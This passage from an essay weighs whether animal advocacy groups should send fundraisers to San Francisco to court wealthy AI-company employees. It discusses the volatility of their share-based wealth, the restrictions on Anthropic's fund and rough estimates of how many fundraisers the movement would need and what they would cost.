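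Competition for donors is also a reason to send somebody to San Francisco. One reader of Ransohoff's essay thought the real shortage was of people who could present existing charities in terms the new donors would accept. Leicht worries that money for AI policy will reach only the few organisations already positioned to receive it, even though the donors' views vary enormously. He advises organisations to start building a reputation well before the money arrives. That advice would also suit an animal charity, but he mostly means a record of good work in Washington, and a fundraiser in San Francisco can't build that record, only tell donors about it.

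### Share prices and strings

Most of this wealth is in the shares of two companies in one industry. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the total at perhaps $400 billion but warns that this concentration makes the range of possible outcomes very wide. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that each Anthropic founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which made their combined pledge worth about $21 billion. By November the pledge was worth more than five times as much, and its value could fall just as quickly.

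A charity that hires staff counting on these donations may have to lay them off if AI shares fall. Effective altruists lost much of their expected funding when FTX collapsed in 2022, and Shorb says they have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. But donors at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are not really independent, since bad news for the industry would probably hurt both. It would also reduce the companies' power, so a movement that moved for influence and money could lose both at once.

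Some of the money comes with conditions. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the shares in its new fund for lobbying or political giving. Animal advocates have made much of their progress through laws, so they would need other donors for their lobbying. The fund is also a wholly owned Anthropic company, so a group that relied on it would need Anthropic's goodwill.

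Donors can change a movement's priorities without setting any conditions. When Senterra worked out what the movement could use, it left out some plans partly because they didn't suit Anthropic's staff, and it concentrated on work likely to show results within a few years. This may well be good work, but people who had not yet given anything had already influenced what the movement asked for.

### How many fundraisers the movement needs

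A movement can raise money in San Francisco without moving all its members there. A fundraiser can introduce a donor to charities in India or Poland, arrange a video call with an investigator, and invite campaign leaders to visit when the donor is seriously interested. Weinstock already does this sort of work in the city.

The number of fundraisers needed depends on how well they have to know the donors. About half of Anthropic's employees, or 2,650 people, take part in the matching programme. If one fundraiser could keep in touch with 100 of them, the movement would need 27 fundraisers. If donors would listen only to a real friend, and each advocate could befriend ten of them, it would need 265. These figures are illustrative, and many employees will have no interest in animals, but even 265 people is only 13% of the movement.

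At the $150,000 a year that the movement spends per member, 27 people would cost about $4 million a year and 265 would cost about $40 million. Counting only money that wouldn't have come otherwise, the smaller group would need to bring in about 3% of the $120 million to cover its cost, and the larger group about a third. A sensible movement would start with the smaller group and send more people only if it found that donors wanted personal relationships with its members.

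The first few fundraisers would have the easiest job, because they could approach AI company employees who already care about animals. Later ones would have to persuade employees who don't, or compete with colleagues for the same donors. Investigators and campaigners would mostly help by staying where they are, since fundraisers would need their results to show donors.
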